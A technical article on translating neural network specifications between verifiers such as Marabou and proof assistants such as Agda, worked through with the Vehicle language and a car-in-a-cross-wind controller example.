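# Translating neural network specifications into proof assistants: encodings and provers

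## Two kinds of proof tool and the gap between them

A neural network specification is a formula that a trained network must satisfy, for instance that its output stays below some limit for every input in some range. Translating the specification into a proof assistant means restating that formula in a program that people use to build machine-checked proofs. A result about the network can then serve as one step in a proof about the machine that contains it. Such proofs are needed because engineers have begun to put small networks in charge of physical equipment. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, mention cooling towers at CERN and advisory systems for pilots. A safety claim about such equipment concerns temperatures or distances over its whole working life, and these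 depend on more than the network.

Two kinds of software are relevant to a claim of this kind, and neither can replace the other. A neural network verifier is an automatic solver that decides whether a network satisfies a constraint on its inputs and outputs. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, checks proofs that a person writes, which can be about nearly anything that mathematics can express.

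### What a verifier does with a network

For the purposes of proof, a network is a function that takes in a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and returns another tensor. A tensor's shape lists the size of each dimension. For example, two sensor readings make a tensor of shape 2, and a colour photograph 64 pixels on a side has shape 3 × 64 × 64. A typical network computes its output in successive layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, which are fixed numbers set by training, then adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

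Engineers usually store a trained network in an ONNX file, a common format for this purpose. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the standard language for writing verifier queries. By design, the network stays in the ONNX file, and the query refers to it only as a mathematical function between tensors of stated shapes. The verifier therefore works on the same file that engineers will deploy.

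Such a question is a query, a set of constraints that the verifier tries to satisfy with some input and output. The constraints describe a violation of the property to be proved. For example, if the output must stay below 5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the verifier searches for two inputs between 0 and 1 that make the output 5 or more. Any it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds for every input in the range. Testing could not show this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs. The verifier may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

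*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the state of these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from the permitted range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, bounds that are certain to contain every value the network can produce. If the output bounds exclude the failure, the verification is finished. If they are too loose, the tool splits the problem, for example into the case where a particular ReLU passes its input through and the case where it returns zero, and bounds each case separately. The competition's benchmarks include a 275-parameter network for a stability problem in control and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but a network's inclusion doesn't guarantee that any tool can solve every query about it.

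Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers treat the numbers as exact, so their results can differ near the boundary of a property. For 2026, the organisers re-ran the network on every submitted counterexample and put those that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 in a separate category.

The form of the query limits what a verifier can prove. A query has a finite list of variables, joined by comparisons, "and", "or" and basic arithmetic. Version 2.0 of the language allows several applications of the same network in one query, so a query could in principle cover three control steps, or thirty, but not all future steps. Physics is also hard to express because the language has no derivatives or sines. Benchmark designers get round this by moving the physics into the network. A team working on power grids built the trigonometric equations of power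 flow into the network file, and another team trained a small ReLU network to approximate the flight dynamics of a quadrotor. In the quadrotor case, the verdict is about the approximation, and somebody still has to show how far the real aircraft departs from it.

### What a proof assistant does, and where it stops

In a proof assistant such as Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Imandra, the user defines the relevant objects, states a theorem and supplies a proof, with varying amounts of automatic help. The program checks every step against the rules of its logic. The user can prove properties over unlimited time by induction, showing that the system starts in a good state and that any single step from a good state leads to another good state. Together these show that the system is always in a good state, however long it runs. Some provers also have large libraries of real analysis,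 so proofs can handle derivatives and exponentials directly.

This kind of tool runs into trouble when the single step includes a network. Someone proving a property of ordinary software can reason about parts that have a meaning, such as a variable that holds the speed or a branch that handles braking. Daggitt and colleagues call a network "sub-symbolic" because it lacks such parts. Its intermediate values are numbers without an agreed meaning, so there is no lemma to state about the third layer that would help with the fourth. That leaves only raw arithmetic, and far too much of it for this kind of tool. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, noted that recent formalisations in Rocq had worked with networks of 10 or 20 nodes, while their own example had over 20,000. The variety of operations is also a problem. PyTorch, a standard library for building networks, has about 3,500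 kinds of operation, and the 2026 paper reports that earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers supported three. In a talk on the same work, Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, warned that merely writing the network down may crash the prover.

### Splitting the proof

The way out is to give each tool the part it can handle. Write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world in which that software acts. Let Φ be the system theorem, the safety statement that people actually care about. The task is to prove Φ(W(S(N))). Daggitt and colleagues do so by finding a formula ψ, the network specification, for which two things hold:

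- ψ(N), which the verifier establishes;
- for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))), which a person proves in the proof assistant.

The second statement applies to every function of the right type, including N, so ψ(N) implies Φ(W(S(N))). The verifier supplies ψ(N), and the theorem follows.

The proof assistant never needs the network's parameters. If engineers retrain the network on new data, the long human proof remains valid and only the verifier has to run again. Translation is needed because ψ occurs in both statements, as a query in the verifier's notation and as a hypothesis in the prover's, and the argument holds only if both express the same condition. The 2026 paper describes earlier work by Teuber and colleagues that used pen and paper to join a verifier's result to a proof in the specialised prover KeYmaera X. No software guaranteed that the formula in one tool matched the formula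 in the other.

The same division of labour also works for problems very different from the small example below. Prebet and colleagues (2025) proved a car controller safe for all values of its symbolic parameters, with reaction time and braking power allowed to vary within bounds. They derived conditions for checking neural controllers from that model, and used verification to characterise all the unsafe behaviours of two networks trained in a highway simulator.

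Reachability tools such as CORA and NNV are a more automatic alternative. They analyse the whole system at once, starting from the set of possible initial states and computing a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Nobody has to invent ψ or write an induction, but the guarantee usually covers only a limited number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues put the typical limit at a few hundred, and performance falls quickly as the horizon or the system grows. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 300 steps is half a minute of driving. That may be enough to verify an emergency manoeuvre, but it can't establish that a car never leaves the road.

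A second network can also provide guarantees with no time limit. It is trained to act as a certificate, a function of the system's state that implies permanent safety or stability if it meets certain conditions everywhere. The 2026 paper objects that such a certificate is as opaque as the controller and is itself unverified. The objection about opacity still holds, but the one about verification is now weaker because the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include certificates of this kind for verifiers to check, on networks of up to about 4,000 parameters. Even if a verifier shows that the certificate meets its conditions, concluding that the system is safe forever still requires a theorem outside the query.

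### A car in a cross-wind

A small problem from 1990 shows all of this. Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, gave a machine-checked proof that a simple program keeps a vehicle within three units of its intended course in a variable cross-wind. Imandra, the company that makes the prover of the same name, has published a re-creation of the proof in which every quantity is a whole number and the controller receives only the sign of the vehicle's present and previous positions. Wind speed and vehicle speed can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states, but the proof depends only on the position and the sum of the two speeds. Thirteen combinations of these count as good. Any permitted change in the wind leads from one good combination to another, so the bound on the vehicle's position follows by induction.

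Daggitt and colleagues replaced that controller with a network in 2022. They also allowed fractional quantities and gave the car an imperfect sensor, so a list of thirteen cases no longer suffices. The car travels along a straight road of width 6, and only its sideways motion counts. Four numbers make up the state: the wind speed w, the position y (zero in the middle of the road), the sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. All four start at zero. At each step the environment supplies a wind shift d and a sensor error e, and the new values, marked with a prime, are:

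- w′ = w + d
- y′ = y + v + w′
- s′ = y′ + e
- v′ = v + N(s′, s)

The network N receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. It has no direct information about the wind.

The system theorem Φ is that if |d| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.25 at every step, then |y| ≤ 3 at every step. In the prover, Φ is a statement about every finite list of permitted shifts and errors, of any length. Any future step comes at the end of some such list, so the guarantee has no time limit.

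The theorem depends on N. If N always returns zero and the wind strengthens by 1 at each step, the car's position goes 1, 3, 6, and the car is off the road at the third step. The example is a test of the connection between the tools, and a good controller is not hard to find. The 2022 paper states that the problem is hardly challenging for a network and that 20,000 nodes are far more than it needs.

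An induction over the steps succeeds if N satisfies a condition ψ, which requires N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. ψ does not mention wind, position or time, so a verifier can work on it, but the verifier receives it in a different form. The version that Daggitt showed in his talk has two queries, and the first is to find inputs x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output y0, such that 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. This is the negation of half of ψ, restated for rescaled sensor readings, in which −3.25 becomes 0.09375. Few people would spot a wrong sign in it by eye, and this network has only two inputs, while an image classifier may have 150,000.

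Someone who wants to carry ψ from one tool to the other therefore has several choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. What ψ should be, and in which language to write it. It has to be strong enough to imply Φ, and the verifier has to accept it.
2. Which of its conditions become propositions (statements to prove) and which stay Booleans (values that the prover can compute).
3. How the prover represents tensors, their shapes and the numbers in them.
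4. In what form the verifier's verdict enters the proof: as an axiom, as an explicit assumption, or as evidence that the prover checks for itself.
5. Which prover to use, given what its libraries already contain.

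## Deriving and writing the network's specification

To split the proof, an engineer first has to find ψ, usually by starting to prove the system theorem and continuing until the only missing fact is about the network. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this tends to require deep expertise in the problem domain but no new methods, since people who verify software have been breaking proofs into parts for decades. The car requires only substitution and addition, but a system described by differential equations, such as the drug-dosing controller that Daggitt and colleagues verified in Rocq, requires calculus.

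### From the theorem to ψ

Φ requires the car to stay within 3 units of the middle of the road, so the proof needs a bound on its next position. Call the last two positions y and y′, with y′ the more recent. The readings there were s = y + a and s′ = y′ + b, where a and b are the sensor errors. If d″ is the next shift in the wind, the update rules give the next position as

y″ = y′ + v′ + w′ + d″

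Neither the velocity v′ nor the wind speed w′ has a limit, so the proof has to get rid of both. The velocity rule is v′ = v + N(s′, s), and the position rule, rearranged, is v + w′ = y′ − y. Together they give

y″ = 2y′ − y + N(s′, s) + d″

In a steady wind and without steering, the car would repeat its last sideways move and end up at 2y′ − y. The network and the wind shift account for the rest. Since the network reacts to readings and not to true positions, the last substitution replaces each position with its reading minus the error:

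y″ = (N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s) + a − 2b + d″

The assumptions of the theorem limit everything outside the brackets. The older error contributes at most 0.25, the newer one counts twice and contributes at most 0.5, and the wind shift contributes at most 1. That uses up 1.75 of the 3 units available and leaves 1.25 for the expression in brackets, the only part that depends on the network. While the car is on the road, its position is at most 3 from the middle and its reading at most 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, so the network has to behave well only for readings in that range. Writing p for the current reading and q for the previous one, ψ is therefore:

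for all p and q, if |p| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25, then |N(p, q) + 2p − q| < 1.25

The proof by induction now works. If the last two positions were within 3, both readings were within 3.25, so ψ applies and the next position is within 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. Everything starts at zero, and the first step moves the car only by the first wind shift, which is at most 1.

A prover that follows one state at a time needs a version of this argument that doesn't use two past positions. One invariant that works is |y| ≤ 3, |s − y| ≤ 0.25 and |y + v + w| < 2. The sum y + v + w is where the car would be after the next step if the wind did not change. The calculation above, with the wind shift left out, shows that every step keeps the sum's absolute value below 2.

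ψ amounts to an instruction to compute q − 2p, a linear function of two numbers, with an error of less than 1.25. The calculation also shows how the tolerance depends on the equipment. If the road extends R to either side, the wind shifts by at most D and the sensor is off by at most E, the tolerance is R − D − 3E. Doubling the sensor error to 0.5 would cut it from 1.25 to 0.5.

ψ is sufficient for safety but not necessary, which matters when a verifier finds a counterexample. Take a network that computes q − 2p exactly for readings up to 2 and returns nonsense beyond that. The car never strays further than 1.75 from the middle, so no reading ever exceeds 2 and the nonsense does no harm. This network satisfies Φ and fails ψ. An engineer with a counterexample at p = 3 may therefore want to try a different specification before retraining anything. For any tolerance t above 0 and up to 1.25,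 it is enough that the network stays within t for readings up to t + 2. With t = 0.5, that is a stricter demand over a smaller range.

### Writing ψ in Vehicle

Networks learn best from normalised data, so in their 2025 version of the example, Daggitt and colleagues trained the car's network on inputs from 0 to 1. Conventional software converts each reading r, which lies between −4 and 4 metres, to (r + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. The function N in ψ is therefore this scaling followed by the network in the ONNX file.

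This leaves two statements to connect. The system proof needs ψ, which is in metres and which an expert on cars can read, while the verifier needs a formula about the file's own inputs, which have no units. A conversion between the two is generally called an embedding, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for linking the two statements the "embedding gap". A verifier can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and a person working in a prover would have to write out by hand a formula that may have tens of thousands of inputs.

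Vehicle lets the user write ψ in metres and define the scaling as an ordinary function beside it. It is a functional language, so a specification is a list of definitions with no instructions to execute in order. Its designers kept it outside any prover, partly because provers handle large networks badly. Here is the car's specification, adapted from theirs with different names:

```
type Readings = Tensor Real [2]
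type Change   = Tensor Real [1]
now    = 0
before = 1

@network
controller : Readings -> Change

scale : Readings -> Readings
scale r = [ (r ! now + 4) / 8 , (r ! before + 4) / 8 ]

plausible : Readings -> Bool
plausible r = -3.25 <= r ! now    <= 3.25 and
              -3.25 <= r ! before <= 3.25

steersBack : Readings -> Bool
steersBack r =
  -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! now) - (r ! before) < 1.25

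@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . plausible r => steersBack r
```

The exclamation mark looks up an element of a tensor, so `r ! now` is the current reading. TheTOKEN `=>` means "implies". The last line is ψ, which covers every tensor of two real numbers because `forall` ranges over the whole type.

Vehicle has dependent types, which can contain values. The type `Tensor Real [2]` includes the tensor's shape, so the compiler can reject `r ! 2`, which refers to a nonexistent third reading, before a verifier runs. The compiler can't detect swapped readings, since both orders have the same shape. The names `now` and `before` are meant to make that mistake visible to a human reader.

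The lines that begin with `@` connect the specification to things outside it. A `@network` declaration gives only the network's name and type, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the 2022 compiler already read the type from the file and compared it with the declared type. `@property` marks a statement that the network must satisfy.

The car's specification doesn't need the other two declarations, `@parameter` and `@dataset`, which bring in values from outside. `@parameter` is for a number that may not be known in advance. For instance, if the limits on wind and sensor error were parameters, the same specification would also work for a car with a better sensor. `@dataset` is for data too large to write out, such as the images in a robustness property, which requires that small changes to an image not affect its classification.

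The same specification can also guide training, which is useful because a network trained only on data often fails it. Vehicle turns the property into a loss function by replacing logic with arithmetic. In the version Daggitt showed in his talk, true becomes 0 and false becomes 1, "A or B" becomes the product AB, and "A and B" becomes A + B − AB. The result measures how false the property is, and training can reduce it by gradient descent. A low loss doesn't prove that the property holds, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

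### From ψ to two queries

To produce output that a verifier accepts, the compiler first replaces each helper function with its definition. This leaves the network as the only unknown function, and the property is that for all p and q between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output for the scaled readings, plus 2p − q, lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

A query has to describe a violation, so the compiler negates this statement. The negation is that some p and q in the range make the sum at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Since either failure would refute ψ, the compiler writes a separate query for each.

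Next it has to remove the function. In a query, a network is a relation between input variables and output variables, and there is no notation for applying it to an expression. The compiler introduces x0 and x1 for the two inputs and y0 for the output, puts y0 wherever the formula applied the network, and records what the inputs must equal:

x0 = (p + 4)/8 and x1 = (q + 4)/8

The query may not mention p and q at all, so the compiler solves these equations and gets p = 8x0 − 4 and q = 8x1 − 4. The range of each reading becomes a range for each input, from (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 to (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. The sum becomes

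y0 + 2(8x0 − 4) − (8x1 − 4) = 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 − 4

Moving the 4 to the other side turns "at most −1.25" into "at most 2.75", and "at least 1.25" into "at least 5.25". Multiplying the second inequality by −1 puts it in the same form as the first. For the verifier Marabou, these are the two queries:

```
Query 1                        Query 2

x0 >= 0.09375                  x0 >= 0.09375
x0 <= 0.90625                  x0 <= 0.90625
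x1 >= 0.09375                  x1 >= 0.09375
x1 <= 0.90625                  x1 <= 0.90625
16x0 - 8x1 + y0 <= 2.75        -16x0 + 8x1 - y0 <= -5.25
```

If Marabou proves both unsatisfiable, ψ holds. In 2022, Marabou took about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop to do this for the network of over 20,000 nodes, in a version of the example without scaling.

We can check the numbers with the network that always returns zero, which let the car drift off the road. At x0 = 0.9 and x1 = 0.5, the expression 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 is 10.4, which is above 5.25, so Query 2 is satisfiable. Vehicle converts such a counterexample back into the user's units, here a current reading of 3.2 metres and a previous reading of 0. In metres, the sum is 0 + 2 × 3.2 − 0 = 6.4, which is outside the tolerance of 1.25.

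An error in the ranges would be harder to notice than a satisfiable query. In the intermediate compilation steps that Daggitt and colleagues printed in 2022, the bounds on the readings are reversed, as 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies that, so a verifier would correctly report such a query as unsatisfiable for any network. This is only a slip in an illustration, but in a real project it would make every network pass, and the system proof would then rest on an untested statement. A simple precaution is to delete the last line of each query and confirm that the verifier then finds a solution.

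The algebra was easy here because each reading feeds exactly one input. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) treat the general case in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (first circulated as *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers*). In one of their examples, the network's inputs are x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1, so the compiler has to solve two simultaneous equations to get a0 = 0.5(x0 + x1) and a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1). A compiler for a general-purpose solver could skip this step and declare a0 and a1 as extra variables, but the query language of neural network verifiers doesn't allow them.

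Solving becomes slow for large inputs. The standard method for n linear equations takes time proportional to n³ in the worst case, and even the small images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection have 784 pixels. Daggitt and colleagues avoid most of this work by trying to solve for a whole tensor at once, turning to its rows and elements only if that fails. With this method, compilation time for a robustness property and a monotonicity property grew linearly with the number of inputs, which they varied between 100 and 6,000. When they forced the compiler to work element by element, robustness specifications for even fairly small networks soon became impractical. They also compiled all ten properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, into 42 queries in about half a second.

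Compilation also affects how long the verifier takes. Naively compiling a specification that mentions f(a) twice, such as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1", would produce two copies of the network, and each extra copy may multiply the solving time. The compiler therefore merges applications of the network whose inputs must be equal. It does this after solving the equations, because another line in the specification can make two inputs with different names equal.

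### Specifications that the compiler rejects

Some statements are easy to write in Vehicle but have no corresponding query, often because they nest a "there exists" and a "for all" inside one another. In "there is a number L such that the output is at most L for every input in the range", for example, the verifier would have to find an L and then establish that no input breaks it. A query can check whether suitable values exist, and negation turns a single "for all" into that kind of check, but negating this whole statement only swaps the two quantifiers. The user can often get round this by making L a parameter and supplying a number, which leaves only the "for all".

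In 2022 the compiler rejected any property that contained both universal and existential quantifiers. The algorithm that Daggitt and colleagues describe, however, accepts "every input satisfies A, and some input satisfies B" by compiling the two halves separately. Properties can also quantify over the positions in a tensor, because the compiler can write out the finitely many cases.

Non-linear terms are another obstacle. A term is linear if it multiplies variables only by constants, as 2p does, so the product of two variables is non-linear. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed, so a specification that mentions it will often be non-linear in the speed. In 2025 Vehicle rejected such specifications because Marabou accepts only linear constraints. The VNN-LIB compiler can accept non-linear constraints on the user's variables, but few verifiers can yet handle the resulting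 queries.

Solving for the user's variables can also be impossible. In 2022 the compiler could not handle even f(v + 2), because it had no step that rearranged x0 = v + 2 into v = x0 − 2. It would have rejected the car's specification with the scaling included. The newer algorithm uses a plug-in algebra solver, which determines how much it can undo. A solver for linear equations handles sums and scalings, and one that also solves quadratics allows squares.

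Some inputs leave too few equations for any such solver. Suppose the network receives a + b, where a and b are positive and appear nowhere else. The equation x0 = a + b eliminates b but leaves no equation to solve for a, so the algorithm as published stops with an error. In their 2025 account of the compiler, Daggitt and colleagues also list Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables from inequalities and would reduce this example to x0 > 0.

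A rejection without an explanation is not much help when a specification runs to more than 300 lines, as some do. The non-linear product may be inside a helper function that is harmless elsewhere. For example, a function that multiplies its two arguments is linear when one of them is the constant 2, and non-linear when both are variables. In *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers*, Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023) explain a rejection by running the type checker a second time. For this run, the compiler erases the ordinary types and uses new typing rules that track whether each expression is linear, or which quantifiers it contains. The type checker builds a derivation that shows how it reached each type, and the compiler can use this to trace the non-linear term back to the lines that produced it.

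### VNN-LIB 2.0

Marabou's own notation is enough for the car, but each verifier used to have its own, and the first version of VNN-LIB only partly fixed this. It never defined its syntax formally, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. Nor did it define what a query means, which made it impossible to prove that a compiler translates into it correctly. In version 2.0, Roy and colleagues supply both, along with a type system. After a line with the version number, the car's first query looks like this:

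```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so the last line is the familiar 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. The declaration gives the shape and number type of each tensor but doesn't name a file. Whoever runs the verifier specifies which ONNX file belongs to `controller`, so engineers can export a network again without editing the query. However, the wrong network also fits this declaration if it has two inputs and one output.

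The typing rules require every index to fit the declared shape and both sides of a comparison to have the same number type. They exclude even `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, because types come from variables and this comparison has none. An author who wants a verdict that allows for rounding declares a floating-point type such as `float32`. Declaring `real` explicitly permits the verifier to treat the numbers as exact, and the author accepts that the verdict may then be wrong for the network as it runs.

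Under the semantics, given a network file for each declaration, a query is true if some input tensors of the declared types make every assertion true. Roy and colleagues wrote the syntax, the typing rules and this semantics in Agda, so Agda has checked that the definitions fit together, and others can use them in proofs about queries.

ONNX has no formal semantics, and the format keeps changing. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for a subset of it, but by 2026 the group had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define everything in their Agda development relative to a "network theory", a list of things that somebody else must supply, including the number types, what counts as a model, how to add, multiply and compare tensors, and the mathematical function that each model computes. Supplying these for one version of ONNX gives a complete definition of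 VNN-LIB for that version. This is a sensible way to keep the standard from going out of date with each ONNX release. For now, though, a verdict on the car's controller depends on how the verifier's programmers read the ONNX documentation, and the Agda code can't be used to check whether they read it correctly.

The formalisation also does not show that any particular compiler or verifier is correct. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported an Agda proof, based on formal models of the languages involved, that Vehicle's compilation to queries and to loss functions is sound. They had not proved this for the code that Vehicle generates for provers. The algorithm for VNN-LIB 2.0 so far has only an informal argument for its correctness. Most of the algorithm's steps change one part of the formula at a time and can be checked separately. Daggitt and colleagues leave a full proof, relative to a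 network theory, for future work.

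## Deciding which conditions become propositions

After Marabou shows that both of the car's queries are unsatisfiable, the compiler has to translate ψ again, this time into code for a proof assistant. Most of this translation is direct because provers can express nearly everything that Vehicle can, but truth values are the exception. Vehicle has a single type for them, `Bool`, which covers both the comparison `r ! now <= 3.25` and the whole property `safe`. Agda, Rocq and Lean separate Booleans, which the prover can compute, from propositions, which someone has to prove.

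The compiler therefore has to sort the conditions in a specification into propositions and Booleans, and for some conditions only one of these is possible. "For all x, f(x) ≥ 0", where f is the network, must be a proposition, because computing its truth value would take the network's definition and a method that covers infinitely many inputs. In the prover, f is opaque, which means that it has a type but no definition, and the method is part of the verifier. The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean, because an `if` uses a value to select one of two results, and a proposition without a proof doesn't provide that value.

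The type of a condition determines whether it becomes a proposition, and a condition can be a Boolean even if Agda can't evaluate it. For one particular x, `f x > 0` can be a Boolean because comparing two rational numbers always ends in true or false. Agda can't evaluate the comparison while f is opaque, but the user can still prove things about `if f x > 0 then ...` by considering both cases.

In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues had the user decide which conditions were propositions. The language had separate types, `Prop` and `Bool`, and the car's property was a `Prop`. By 2026, they preferred to keep the distinction out of the language, because people who work in machine learning may never have encountered it. The compiler therefore has to determine which conditions become propositions.

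### How the compiler chooses

The compiler makes the choice with its type checker. As when it explains a rejection, it runs the checker again under different rules, this time about Booleans and propositions. The 2026 paper illustrates the method with a small specification, shown here with one function renamed:

```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

step : Real -> Real
step r = if neg (r <= 0) then 0 else 1

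@property
safe : Bool
safe = neg (forall x . step x <= f x)
```

The function `step` returns 0 for positive numbers and 1 for all others. `safe` means that the network's output is below `step` for at least one input. This property is artificial, but it uses `neg` in two places that need different translations.

The compiler first replaces every Boolean operation with an overloaded one, which has several implementations under one name. Many languages overload `+`, for example, to add both whole numbers and fractions. The operations "and", "not" and "implies", the comparison ≤ and the type of truth values each get a Boolean and a propositional implementation. The Boolean "and" computes a truth value from two others, while the propositional "and" builds a new statement. In Agda that statement is a type of pairs, because a proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B. Functional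 programmers call such a collection of overloaded operations a type class, and each complete set of implementations an instance.

Under the typing rules, `forall` takes a proposition and returns a proposition, and `if` takes a Boolean as its condition. The compiler translates any other condition according to where it occurs.

The type checker goes through the definitions in order. For each one, it collects type constraints, with placeholders for whatever it can't yet determine, and a constraint solver tries to fill in the placeholders. The solver can't choose an instance for `neg`, because `not b` is valid for both Booleans and propositions. The compiler therefore generalises the function by adding a parameter for the instance, which each later use can supply. In `step`, the result of `neg` is the condition of an `if`, so this use gets the Boolean instance, and the comparison inside it becomes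 Boolean too. In `safe`, the argument of `neg` begins with `forall`, so this use gets the propositional instance, as does the comparison under the quantifier.

Haskell and Agda would reject this pair of instances by default. They normally choose an instance by the type it applies to, and these two have no type parameter to tell them apart. Vehicle can allow the overlap because its users cannot write their own instances.

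Finally, the compiler removes the overloading by making one copy of each generalised function for each instance in use, so `neg` becomes `negBool` and `negProp`. A function used in ten `if` conditions still needs only one Boolean copy. The result is below in slightly simplified Agda, where `postulate` gives f a type without defining it, ℚ is the type of rational numbers, `Set` is the type of propositions, and ≤ᵇ is the Boolean version of ≤.

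```
postulate f : ℚ → ℚ

negBool : Bool → Bool
negBool b = not b

negProp : Set → Set
negProp A = ¬ A

step : ℚ → ℚ
step r = if negBool (r ≤ᵇ 0) then 0 else 1

safe : negProp (∀ x → step x ≤ f x)
```

The last line only states the property, and its proof has to come from the verifier's verdict.

Before generating Agda code, the compiler represents this result in an intermediate language, which is Vehicle's own language plus a propositional counterpart for each Boolean operation. The code generators for all the provers take this representation as input, which helps keep each generator under 1,000 lines.

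The car's specification needs no duplicates. Its helper functions `plausible` and `steersBack` also start out undecided, but both become propositions because they occur only under the `forall` in `safe`. This is the usual case, and Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes the whole translation as lifting a specification's functions to `Set` in Agda and `Prop` in Rocq.

### Specifications that the pass rejects

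A quantifier inside the condition of an `if` causes an error:

```
if (forall x . f x > 0) then 2 else 3
```

The `forall` makes the condition a proposition, but the `if` requires a Boolean. No instance satisfies both constraints, so the solver fails, and the user gets an error message instead of a file that Agda would reject. Moving the quantifier into a helper function doesn't avoid the error, because the helper then returns a proposition wherever it is used.

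An early edition of Vehicle's manual banned such conditions only in specifications meant for a theorem prover. A later edition, *Logic*, extended the ban to all specifications and gave "query dependency" as a second reason. This presumably means that the verifier would have to settle the condition before the compiler could put 2 or 3 into the remaining queries. The 2026 edition of *Logic* lists `if` as fully supported for all four provers and no longer mentions the restriction, but the typing rules in the 2026 paper still imply it.

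The manual's ban covered only infinite domains. Vehicle's *Quantifiers* explains that a `forall` over the three positions of a vector is equivalent to three comparisons joined by "and", which a prover can compute. The published typing rule makes no exception for this case, so it is safer to write out the comparisons inside an `if`. When both branches are truth values, the user can also avoid the `if`, because "if C then A else B" is equivalent to "C implies A, and not-C implies B". C may be a proposition in this form, but the verifier's limits on quantifiers still apply.

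The pass can also reject a specification that makes sense. Suppose a function takes a truth value b, tests it with `if b then ...`, and elsewhere joins it to a quantified statement, as in `b and (forall x . ...)`. The `if` requires b to be a Boolean, but the `and` requires it to be a proposition. Someone writing Agda by hand would keep b as a Boolean and use the proposition "b equals true" in the `and`, but the published method does not insert this conversion.

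### The soundness theorem

Daggitt and colleagues state a soundness theorem for the pass. If the input specification is well-typed and the pass succeeds, the output specification is also well-typed and differs from the input only in its Boolean expressions. Each Boolean expression in the input corresponds to one or more expressions with the same meaning in the output, since the pass can create copies such as `negBool` and `negProp`.

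The proof that each stage preserves the meaning is a paragraph of prose that no prover has checked. It assumes that the type checker, the constraint solvers and the copying step are all correct. Overloading affects only the Boolean operations. If the solver succeeds, a consistent division into Booleans and propositions exists. Copying then removes every reference to the type class, so only definite operations remain.

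The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the two implementations of each operation agree. This is worth checking because the Boolean instance in the paper's code implements implication as `Or`. Taken literally, this would turn `a => b` inside an `if` condition into "a or b", which has the opposite truth value whenever b is false. For example, when a and b are both false, the implication is true but "a or b" is false. The correct implementation would be "not a, or b".

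This may well be a misprint. The type class in the paper also lacks an entry for negation, which the worked example needs, so the listing is not a complete copy of the compiler's code. If the compiler does contain the error, it would affect few specifications, but the consequences for those would be serious. The implication in the car's property uses the propositional entry, which is correct, so ψ would be translated correctly. But if an `if` condition contained an implication, the prover would receive a different statement from the one the verifier had checked, and would treat it as established. Anyone with such a specification can check for the error by exporting it and reading the condition in the generated file.

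The theorem doesn't cover the final stage, in which separate code turns the intermediate language into text for a particular prover. The user has to trust that code along with the rest of the compiler.

### Where each prover draws the line

The provers differ in how strictly they separate the two kinds of condition:

| Prover | Type of a property | What an `if` accepts | Can the condition be "for all x, f(x) > 0"? |
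|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | `Set` | a Boolean | not without an extra axiom |
| Rocq with MathComp | `Prop` | a Boolean | only after a classical conversion |
| Lean | `Prop` | a proposition with a decision procedure | only with a classical instance |
| Isabelle/HOL | `bool` | any formula | yes |
| Imandra | `bool` | a Boolean | no |

"Classical" here means assuming that every statement is either true or false, even when nobody can compute which. Agda doesn't assume this, which can matter for an exported property. To establish `safe` in the example above, the verifier finds an input where the network's output is below `step`. But the exported statement is only that not all inputs give an output of at least `step`, and Agda has no general way to recover the input from that. An engineer whose system proof needs the input should write the property with `exists`.

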